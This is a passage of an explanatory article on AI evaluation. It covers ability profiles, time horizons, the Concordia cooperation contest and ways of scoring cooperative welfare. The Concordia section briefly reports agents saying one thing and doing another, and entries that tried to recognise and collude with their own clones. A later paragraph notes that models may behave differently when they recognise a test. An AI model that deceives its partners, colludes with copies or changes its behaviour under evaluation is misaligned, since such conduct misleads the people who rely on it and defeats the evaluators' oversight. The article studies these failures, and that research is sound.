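| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the mean rewards of people and Q-learning was not statistically significant. The reported statistics imply that a human lead of more than about 0.05 is unlikely, but 20 tests are too few to show that the two were equal. Both did worse in more complex environments, although complexity accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% in Q-learning's.

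Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence against their test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, but it matched university staff, so the test failed to measure most of the difference between them. Programs had already achieved reasonable scores on ordinary IQ tests without being generally intelligent. The researchers concluded that a test can be valid for people, or for machines, without measuring both on the same scale.

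The trial favoured Q-learning in several ways. The researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that the environments were small enough for Q-learning to tabulate all their states. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, nothing happened by chance after the start, and people could not apply what they had learned in one exercise to another. The prototype gave everyone the same levels of complexity, so the trial did not test the adaptive part of the design.

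Like Legg and Veness, the researchers judged their test by whether it produced the ranking they expected, but here they had strong independent grounds for expecting it. The people could read, plan a journey and deal with colleagues, and Q-learning could do none of these things. Their nearly equal averages measured one narrow skill, learning a repeating pattern on an unfamiliar map, and a reader could not tell from the averages how narrow that skill was.

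### Profiles of ability

Hernández-Orallo later turned to measuring separate abilities. His review *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* is subtitled "From task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement". His OECD chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* sets out 14 abilities, chosen because a system might have some without the others.

The most developed version so far is in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which Hernández-Orallo co-authored. It begins with the weakness of averages. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known set of mathematics problems, but we can't tell from this figure whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. The figure is also a poor guide to the model's average on other mathematics tests.

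Zhou and colleagues rate each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. A rating of 0 means that the question doesn't require the ability, and the top category is "5 or above". For example, suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

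The last two of the 18 scales rate features of a question that distort scores. One rates how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one from its training data. The other rates its volume. Ten easy sums marked as a single question require no more mathematical ability than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only 60% of the time. A separate scale rates how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

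After checking that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, the researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then tested 15 language models, plotted each model's success against the level of demand on each scale, and derived an ability score from each curve. In their illustration, a system has the abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system is predicted to fail because its second ability is too low for the task, and high scores for other abilities can't make up for that. Averages would suggest success, since the system's abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands only 1.25.

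The profiles also help explain differences between models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that work through a problem in writing before answering scored higher on reasoning and, to the researchers' surprise, on understanding other minds. Many existing tests measured something other than what their designers claimed, or lacked questions at some levels of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate a model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings. They report that it predicted results on individual questions better than methods without interpretable scales, especially on new tasks and new tests. Successful predictions are better evidence for the approach than a plausible ranking of models would be, because a prediction about a new question can turn out to be wrong. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small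 subset of questions, so that evaluating a model takes less computing.

The scales have no upper limit in principle, but a rating of "5 or above" doesn't distinguish a hard question from a far harder one. As models improve, testers will need new questions and finer ratings at the top. The method also uses written questions to measure understanding of other minds, and a model that correctly predicts where a character will look for an object may still be a poor partner in a game.

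### Time horizons

An evaluator can also report a single number without averaging over tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

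Easy tasks can't dominate this measure the way they dominate Υ. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and the tester adds 100 trivial ones that it always completes. Its average rises from 40% to 70%, but the task length at which it succeeds half the time hardly changes. This length also has a unit that people can interpret, unlike a Υ of 0.141.

A horizon is only one point on the curve of success rate against task length. Two models might both complete half of the four-hour tasks, while one completes 80% of the two-hour tasks and the other completes 80% only of the ten-minute tasks. An employer would much prefer the first. For this reason, evaluators also use horizons at 80% success. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a long multiplication might take a person an hour and a computer a fraction of a second.

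In March 2026, METR corrected the way it fits the curve, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A horizon of 320 minutes could fall to as little as 256. METR's tasks also became too short. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, a tester needs enough tasks that are too long for the model, and METR has too few of these for the strongest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". An average has the same problem when scores approach 100%, as they have on ARC-AGI-1, but a lower bound in hours makes the problem easier to see.

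### What a profile gives up

We often can't tell from a profile which of two agents is more intelligent, because one clearly ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on every scale. If scores on 18 scales were unrelated, one agent would lead on all 18 in only about one in 131,000 comparisons. Real scores tend to rise together, for example when a larger model knows more about every subject. Clear rankings are therefore more common than that, but many pairs will remain unranked.

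This is a serious loss for Legg and Hutter, because they wanted a scale on which researchers could compare any two algorithms and see whether the field was making progress. But when *Universal Intelligence* lists the desirable properties of a test, it allows the result to be "a scalar value, or perhaps a vector" (a list of numbers, such as a profile), depending on one's view of intelligence.

A profile also covers only the abilities that someone thought to include. Υ does not depend on such a list, so an ability that nobody has named can still raise an agent's score, although the total would not show where the increase came from.

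Performance curves raise the same problem as profiles. Two averages can both summarize the same curves correctly and still rank the agents differently. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe sketch four imaginary agents whose rewards vary in different ways with the complexity of the environment. An average dominated by simple environments gives each agent a different rank. An average over ever more complex environments gives three of them 0.2 and the fourth, which came second in the first ranking, 0.15.

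Anyone who needs a single number can calculate one from a profile by specifying the mix of tasks. Suppose one model succeeds at 90% of technical tasks and 40% of tasks that involve other people, and a second succeeds at 60% and 80%. In a job where 80% of the tasks are technical, the first model averages 80% and the second 64%. In a job with the opposite mix, the first averages 50% and the second 76%. A profile can't be recovered from its average, because many profiles have the same average.

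## Which other agents a test should contain

Any score for dealing with other agents, whether an average or one line of a profile, depends on who those agents are. Legg and Hutter's set of environments includes every co-player that a computer could simulate. AIXI is incomputable, so no environment in the set contains it as a co-player. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score without being tested with another AIXI.

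### The grain of truth problem

AIXI learns to predict any computable environment because its prior gives some weight to every such environment. If another AIXI is present, the true environment is not computable and has no weight, so the proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate no longer applies. Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the truth some weight. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in an endlessly repeated game give some prior probability to one another's actual policies, and each plays the best reply to its beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its policy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the best replies of players who believe their opponents come from that class.

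*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of a class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each round t, the class has a policy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It also has a policy that defects only after the opponent has defected. A player who is sure that its opponent will start defecting in round 11 does best to start in round 10, unless it cares very little about later rounds. That policy is also in the class, as are the best replies to less certain beliefs. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round onwards.

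If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the class may no longer contain a player's best reply. A player who may be facing tit-for-tat can have a reason to offer cooperation again after a run of mutual defection, and no policy in the class does that. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adding the new best reply changes what the other player should believe, so that player may need a new best reply too, and so on without end. Starting with the class of all policies doesn't solve the problem either, because this class is uncountable, which usually makes it impossible to define a useful prior over it, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

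The problem is less serious for a test of fixed length, because a computable environment can contain a finite table that imitates AIXI, though no such table can imitate it in an interaction that never ends.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving every agent access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A question names a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. A reflective oracle must follow two rules:

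- If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.

In every other case the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose T outputs 1 half the time, outputs 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer yes for any p below 0.5 and no for any p above 0.8, but either answer is allowed for p from 0.5 to 0.8.

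Letting the oracle answer at random avoids a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so either answer breaks the rules. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither rule applies.

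An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, A and B. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2

where V(A) and V(B) are the future rewards it expects after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. If V(A) is 0.7 and V(B) is 0.4, this probability is 0.65. The agent asks whether the probability exceeds 1/2 and takes action A if the answer is yes. An agent that works this way needs only a computer and the oracle, so it belongs to the class of things that a computer with the oracle can run. Its prior can cover every environment in the same class. It therefore has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power", in the words of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

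Nobody could fill a practical test with such agents. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can keep improving its approximation of the oracle's answers but can't determine when an approximation is good enough. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, also report that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The later paper supplies the proof.

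The solution allows environments that contain the agent's equals, but gives them little weight. The ideal Bayesian agent's program is remarkably short for something so capable, because it specifies only a prior and a rule for choosing actions. But each bit of that program still lowers the environment's weight, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' complaint that capable co-players are rare still applies.

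### Equals that fail to cooperate

Agents that can predict one another don't necessarily do well together. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, and permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Agents that don't know the rules of the game may not even get that far. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior, like the one that stopped AIXI from exploring, so neither risks departing from its routine.

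Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. The random draws make it explore enough to overcome a bad prior. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to its best reply approaches 1.

The "embedded" agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions along with everything else, whereas standard theory treats an agent's policy as separate from the world it is learning about. An embedded agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, an embedded agent cooperates because it expects its copy to choose as it does. Standard game theory recommends defecting, since neither player's choice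 affects the other's.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the payoffs are the ones used earlier (0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 1 and 0 if only one player defects), and an agent believes that the other will match its choice with probability q. It then expects 0.6q from cooperating and 1 − 0.8q from defecting, so it should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

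This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to receive. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and its supporters would still defect. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential answer partly by appealing to Occam's razor. A program that describes a whole world can specify a shared design once and reuse it, so worlds with similar agents have shorter programs and higher prior weight. The Darwin-Wallace distribution instead adds the full length of the design again for every copy.

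A tester doesn't need to decide which of the two decision theories is right. In either case, an agent may cooperate with its own copies and exploit everyone else, so good results in tests with copies are weak evidence of how it treats strangers.

### Simple learners in company

Ideal agents are too powerful to build, but the co-players in Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' 2012 experiments were about as simple as learning agents can be. The experiments were inspired by the Darwin-Wallace distribution and extended the test that had compared people with Q-learning. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones as they moved around nine connected cells. An uncollected reward lost half its value each round, and agents that shared a cell split its reward.

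Six agents took part. Three came from the earlier trials: the random agent, the follower, which chases Good, and the "oracle", which foresees Good's moves (and has nothing to do with reflective oracles). The other three were learners: Q-learning and two variants of it. SARSA also takes account of the action it will choose next, and QV-learning keeps a separate estimate of how good each situation is. The researchers tuned the learners' settings for playing alone, then tried them in different company over 100 environments. When the agents competed, the learners scored as follows:

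| Agents present | Learners' average reward |
|---|---|
| Each learner alone, 10,000 rounds | approaching the follower's 0.5 |
| All six agents | near 0, no better than the random agent |
| Three learners and the random agent, 10,000 rounds | below 0.02 |
| Three learners only, 100,000 rounds | near 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

The follower still collected a good share of the rewards alongside the oracle, so the oracle did not cause the collapse. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the learners' tables, which need a separate entry for every arrangement of agents. Counting only positions, a learner faces up to 648 arrangements when alone, 52,488 with two co-players and about 38 million with five. In 10,000 rounds, it could encounter only a tiny fraction of those 38 million. The random agent was especially harmful because its moves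 multiplied the arrangements and had no pattern to learn.

In the cooperative settings, every agent received the average of everyone's rewards. With all six agents present, the learners did as poorly as before. When the three learners shared rewards with only the random agent, they did even worse than in competition, because averaging makes it hard to tell whose move earned the reward. Without the random agent and with many more rounds, they did slightly better than in competition. SARSA improved the most and QV-learning the least.

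The last experiment set a team of two Q-learning agents against a team of two SARSA agents. The teams did about equally well, but within each team one member averaged around 0.13 and the other stayed close to 0. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues could not tell what role the weaker member played. They also sorted each pair by result before averaging, which would produce some gap by chance even between identical agents.

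These experiments support their conclusion that unintelligent co-players can make a test much harder, but the added difficulty may have little to do with social intelligence, because the test can reward agents for ignoring one another. The follower ignores everyone except Good and Evil, and it easily outscored all three learners when other agents were present. A Q-learning agent that ignored its co-players' positions would have kept its Q-table small and might also have done better.

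Environments with longer descriptions were still harder for the learners, so co-players seem to add to the environment's difficulty without replacing it. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guess that people would cope with many co-players and so finally outscore Q-learning, but they tested no people, and the only algorithms they tested store every situation separately. Scores might not drop in the same way for methods that build a model of the world or generalise across similar situations.

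### The Concordia contest

Later tests gave the co-players recognisable social strategies. The Melting Pot benchmark placed reinforcement learning agents among unfamiliar co-players in mixed-motive situations and became the basis of a contest. Smith and colleagues applied the idea to language models in the Concordia contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. In Concordia, agents describe in ordinary language what they are trying to do, and a language model acting as game master determines what happens.

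In the contest, the substrate is the set of rules for an interaction, the focal agent is the agent under test, and the background population is the set of co-players that the organisers supply. Copies of the focal agent form the majority of the group in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. In a group of five, for example, a resident test might have four copies of the focal agent and one background agent, and a visitor test might have one focal agent and four background agents.

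Smith and colleagues take the two modes from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a few newcomers with a different strategy can take over a population. Resident mode tests whether the focal agents' cooperation survives uncooperative background agents, or whether cooperation stays stable when the background agents are cooperative. In visitor mode with a cooperative majority, the focal agent has to recognise the local customs and adapt to them.

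Testing in resident mode alone would overrate an agent that cooperates only with its copies. Suppose each pair in the group of five plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and the background agents copy their partner's last move. In the long run, an agent that cooperates only with its copies averages 0.5 as a resident and 0.2 as a visitor, while an agent that cooperates with everyone who cooperates averages 0.6 in both modes.

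The contest used five substrates:

| Environment | Situation | Abilities the designers thought it required |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourites try to choose the same pub, which may turn out to be closed | persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
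| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | negotiation, calculation |
| Labour collective action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning the day's wages | persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State formation | Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers' support | negotiation, persuasion |

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by using a better one. The teams wrote only the surrounding software, which could store memories, do calculations and choose the model's prompts. They had two months to practise on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 scenarios, with scenarios and background players that were new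 to every team.

### How the contest scored cooperation

In the protocol, a focal agent's score depends on the proportion of agents in the group that play cooperative strategies. This avoids comparing one agent's welfare with another's, but the designers must decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative. In the contest, a language model scored each agent on the outcomes it achieved, and the focal agents' individual results determined the ranking. Smith and colleagues justify using individual results by designing the scenarios so that an agent has to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself. This justification depends on how well the scenarios do this, and some deliberately included uncooperative co-players, against whom a good result may require caution more than cooperation.

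The organisers rescaled each scenario's scores to run from 0 for the theoretical minimum to 1 for the maximum. In a scenario with possible scores from −10 to 30, for example, a raw score of 10 becomes 0.5. They ranked the agents mainly by Elo rating, a system also used in chess, which depends on who did better in each comparison.

The average score was 0.426. In one scenario the agents averaged nearly 90% of the maximum, but in most they did relatively poorly. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent. The highest-rated entry had an Elo rating of 1588 and the baseline had 1477, a gap that on the usual Elo scale means winning about 65% of comparisons.

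Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled the scenarios with the abilities in the table. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising uncooperative acts and punishing them appropriately, for example by putting pressure on a colleague who works through a strike. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly by being better at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

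These diagnoses are plausible but shaky, because with five environments it is hard to separate an ability from the setting in which it appears. Persuasion appears in the descriptions of all the environments except haggling, so a low score for persuasion may partly mean that agents found haggling easier for some other reason. Only the reality show required following conventions, and only the pubs required coordination.

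Some of the failures had little to do with social ability. Agents drifted from their task or lost track of their goals, and the language model sometimes produced nothing relevant. Several teams found that their agents said they would do one thing and then did another. This would damage cooperation whatever its cause, but a stronger model might do it much less. Every entry used the same small model from 2024, so the average of 0.426 is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

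### From designed co-players to unknown ones

Designed co-players make results easier to interpret. The background agents included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do. If a conditional cooperator turns against the focal agent, a tester who knows its strategy can look for the move that caused the change. If the tester doesn't know the co-player's strategy, they might not be able to tell whether the focal agent made a mistake or never had a chance of cooperation.

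Keeping the test scenarios secret shows whether an agent has merely learned the practice scenarios. This was a real problem, as several teams reported much lower scores on the hidden scenarios. But the hidden scenarios were new versions of the same five situations, with different times, places and numbers of players, so they give less evidence about how an agent would behave in a new kind of situation or with a kind of co-player the designers had not imagined.

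The small number of scenarios would limit the evidence even if the designers had no blind spots. If an agent cooperates successfully with 14 co-players drawn at random from a large population, it could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, fail with up to about 19% of that population. Hand-picked co-players support an even weaker conclusion, because nobody knows which population they represent.

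The final round provides a rough check on whether good results with designed co-players carry over to others. The organisers took the five entries with the highest ratings, added the baseline and made them play with one another:

| Agent | Elo rating with designed co-players | Elo rating among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
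| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The entry that led the first round finished last by Elo in the second, and the entry that had placed fourth won. The winner's designer had instructed it to look for common ground with the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. The correlation between the two rankings of the five entries is −0.5, so the first round didn't help predict the second.

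Five agents are too few to show that the two kinds of ability conflict, and these five started only 26 points apart. When Smith and colleagues combined the first-round results in other ways, the eventual winner's position in that round varied from second to thirteenth. Three other methods put megamind fourth in the final and the baseline last. The designed co-players could not reliably rank the strong entries, but they do seem to have separated them from a mediocre one, since four of the five agents beat the baseline in the final on every method.

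Different teams designed the finalists, but the same language model made all their decisions, so they were less varied than they might seem and may have understood one another unusually well. In Meulemans and colleagues' terms, a common origin makes agents similar, and similar agents can find it easier to predict each other and cooperate. A test with agents built on several models, or with people, would be more demanding.

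Two entries tried to exploit similarity directly. Secret AIgent tried to detect its own clones so that they could cooperate, and Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy between resident and visitor modes. Neither did well, finishing 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents in the first round. The approach might work better in a contest with more capable models, and a single rating that combined both modes could then hide how badly such an agent treated strangers.

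The final round also resembles the second level of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' ladder, in which agents that do well at one level become the co-players at the next. Organisers could continue the ladder by adding each year's best entries to the next year's background population. This would supply strategies that no organiser had thought of, although they would all come from people trying to win the same contest. If organisers kept background agents only for their individual success, the population could fill up with skilful exploiters. Reporting results separately for copies, designed co-players and other teams' agents would at least let readers see which kinds of co-player an agent can handle.

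## Whose success a cooperative measure should count

Once a tester has chosen the co-players, an agent's rank can still depend on whose rewards the test counts. Suppose two pairs of agents compete, and in one episode the tested agent gets 0.9, its partner gets 0.3, and their two opponents get 0.4 and 0.2. The tester could record any of four scores:

- The agent's own reward is 0.9. The Concordia contest ranked its entries on individual results of this kind.
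- The team reward, here the mean for the agent and its partner, is 0.6. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition of cooperative intelligence uses a reward that all team-mates share.
- Joint welfare, here the mean for all four agents, is 0.45.
- The score of the pair as a single agent is also 0.6, but it belongs to the pair. The tester keeps the two partners together in every environment, whereas a test of one agent's team reward would give that agent many different partners.

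### Three strategies over ten rounds

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this choice matters. Two players play ten rounds with the same payoffs as before (0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 1 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). A tester compares an agent that always defects, one that always cooperates, and tit-for-tat.

Against a defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other nine, so it averages 0.18 and the defector averages 0.28. The average rewards per round for every pairing are as follows, with the tested agent's first:

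| Tested agent | With a cooperator | With a defector | With tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.28, 0.18 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.18, 0.28 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Cooperator | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Suppose half the co-players in one population always cooperate and half always defect. In a second population, tit-for-tat players replace the cooperators. The joint reward is the mean of the two players' rewards.

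| Tested agent | Own reward, cooperators and defectors | Joint reward, cooperators and defectors | Own reward, tit-for-tat and defectors | Joint reward, tit-for-tat and defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.215 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.39 | 0.415 | 0.39 | 0.415 |
| Cooperator | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

In the first population, the defector ranks first by own reward and the cooperator last. Ranking by joint reward reverses the order. When tit-for-tat players replace the cooperators, the defector drops from first to last by own reward. The other two agents keep their scores, because tit-for-tat treats any agent that is never the first to defect exactly as a cooperator would.

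Joint reward ranks the agents in the same order in both populations, but the order changes if the co-players are self-interested and know which agent they face. Such co-players defect against both the cooperator and the defector. Against tit-for-tat, their best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when it is too late for retaliation. The joint reward is then 0.59 for tit-for-tat, 0.5 for the cooperator and 0.2 for the defector. Tit-for-tat also earns the highest reward for itself, 0.54. Retaliating against a co-player that always defects only lowers the total, but the prospect of retaliation can make a co-player that adapts its behaviour cooperate.

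If each pair counts as a team, the team reward in this game equals the joint reward. If the tester treats a pair as one agent, two cooperators or two tit-for-tat players score 0.6, and two defectors score 0.2. This score can't show that the cooperators are easy to exploit, because nobody outside the pair takes part.

### The case for joint welfare

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. On this view, an agent's own reward is not enough, because it leaves out how the other agents fare. The defector's 0.60 in the first population is the same as what two cooperators earn from each other, so we can't tell mutual gain from exploitation by that number alone.

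The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, describes cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. It also says that cooperative intelligence still needs a full definition. In *Cooperative AI*, a personal post, one of its employees favours the definition "an agent's ability to achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare". The unconditional cooperator does badly at achieving its goals, and the defector does badly at promoting social welfare.

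One way to combine the two parts is to add the agent's own reward to α (alpha) times the co-player's reward, where α lies between 0 and 1. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, uses this sum to describe what a partly cooperative agent tries to maximise. As a test score for the first population, it gives

- defector: 0.60 + 0.10α
- tit-for-tat: 0.39 + 0.44α
- cooperator: 0.30 + 0.80α

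The defector ranks first if α is below 3/7, and the cooperator ranks first if α is above it. Tit-for-tat never ranks first, although it is the only one of the three that scores poorly on neither own reward nor joint reward. A tester who wants agents to do well on both could instead set a minimum for each. If the minimums were 0.35 for own reward and 0.40 for joint reward, for example, only tit-for-tat would meet both.

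Joint welfare also depends on things that no player controls. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the individual perspective, which aims to help one agent achieve its goals among others, from the planner perspective, which aims to improve a whole population's welfare through rules and institutions. Baumann tried the planner's approach with pairs of simple learning programs. Without intervention, the programs learned to defect in each of three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When an outside planning agent observed their actions and gave them extra rewards and penalties, they learned to cooperate. They kept cooperating in some games after Baumann switched the planner off, but needed continued intervention in others.

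The same learners would therefore get very different joint-welfare scores with and without the planner. A tester who wants to compare agents has to keep the institutions fixed, and vice versa.

### Adding up different agents' rewards

In a formal test, the designer puts the agents' rewards on a shared scale. People, companies and the AI systems that act for them have no such scale. Suppose two agents can have either outcome X, worth 0.9 to the first and 0.3 to the second, or outcome Y, worth 0.5 and 0.6. The sum is higher for X, at 1.2 compared with 1.1. If someone triples the numbers on the second agent's scale, the sum is higher for Y, at 2.3 compared with 1.8, although neither agent's preferences have changed.

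Multiplying the rewards avoids this problem. The product favours Y by 0.30 to 0.27 on the original scale and by 0.90 to 0.81 after the tripling. Baumann mentions both options. The product comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains compared with having no agreement. Averaging over many games partly brings the problem back, because a game with larger units would again count for more.

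The product also changes the result of the ten-round test. With 0 as the baseline, we can score each pair by the square root of its product, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. Among cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat then scores 0.41, the cooperator 0.30 and the defector 0.10. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the product is 0 because the cooperator gets 0, even though the defector gets 1. Under the sum, the same encounter scores higher than mutual defection. If mutual defection were the baseline, an exploited player's surplus would be negative and the product would no longer be a sensible score.

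Baumann points out that agents can have different ideas of fairness even when everyone's payoffs are known. One may favour the Nash solution and another the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two agents can agree on any outcome along a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5), and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution is (1, 0.5), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent 2/3. If the first agent insists on 1 and the second on 2/3, both get nothing, though each has asked only for what it considers fair. A test that uses either solution as its standard therefore favours one idea of fairness over the other.

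A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives some support for adding agents' utilities together. As Baumann explains, if agents agree about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them means deciding how much one agent's gain counts against another's loss.

Baumann himself suggests judging learning algorithms without such a comparison, by whether the agents reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This requirement is weak because exploiting a cooperator meets it. The defector already has the maximum reward, so any change would leave it worse off. Baumann therefore looks for outcomes that are also Nash equilibria, where these exist. That rules out exploitation, because the cooperator could do better by defecting.

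### Ability and willingness

A low joint-welfare score may mean that an agent can't cooperate or that it won't. Legg and Hutter's framework can't distinguish these cases, because it assumes that every agent's goal is the reward it receives and so treats any failure to collect that reward as a lack of ability.

A tester could use that assumption to separate the two. Suppose an agent plays many rounds with a co-player that always cooperates. The tester first rewards the agent with the pair's mean reward, then with only its own, and records the joint reward both times:

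| Tested agent | Joint reward when paid the pair's mean | Joint reward when paid its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and selfish | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Always cooperates | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Acts at random | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first column shows what each agent can achieve when cooperation is its goal, and the drop between the columns shows how much less it cooperates when it has something to gain by not cooperating. The second agent's scores don't show whether it understands the game, because always cooperating happens to work well with this co-player.

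The method works only if the agent pursues the rewards it is given. Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that current language models are not very strategic or goal-oriented, so a model may cooperate in a test without any strategy. For example, a model that always picks the first option on a list would look perfectly cooperative if "cooperate" came first. Tilli adds that small changes in wording can alter a model's choices, that the prisoner's dilemma probably appears in the model's training data, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

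Tilli would therefore test particular properties one at a time, in many different tasks. Some are mainly abilities, such as predicting how others will respond, and others are tendencies, such as keeping commitments to their own disadvantage or preferring to see others do worse. Separate experiments would establish how each property affects what happens when agents interact. Tilli accepts that a badly defined or missing property could undermine the results, and suggests using simulated encounters to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. Testing the theory in this way is a better use of simulated games than certifying that an agent behaves well.

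Willingness is also hard to express as one number. In Baumann's model, α measures how much an agent cares about its co-player. With the payoffs above and a single round, an agent with an α of 0.5 exploits a cooperator, because defecting is worth 1 to it and cooperating only 0.9. It makes a sacrifice for a defector, because cooperating is then worth 0.5 to it and defecting only 0.3. This is the reverse of tit-for-tat. Baumann proposes that agents estimate each other's α and roughly match it.

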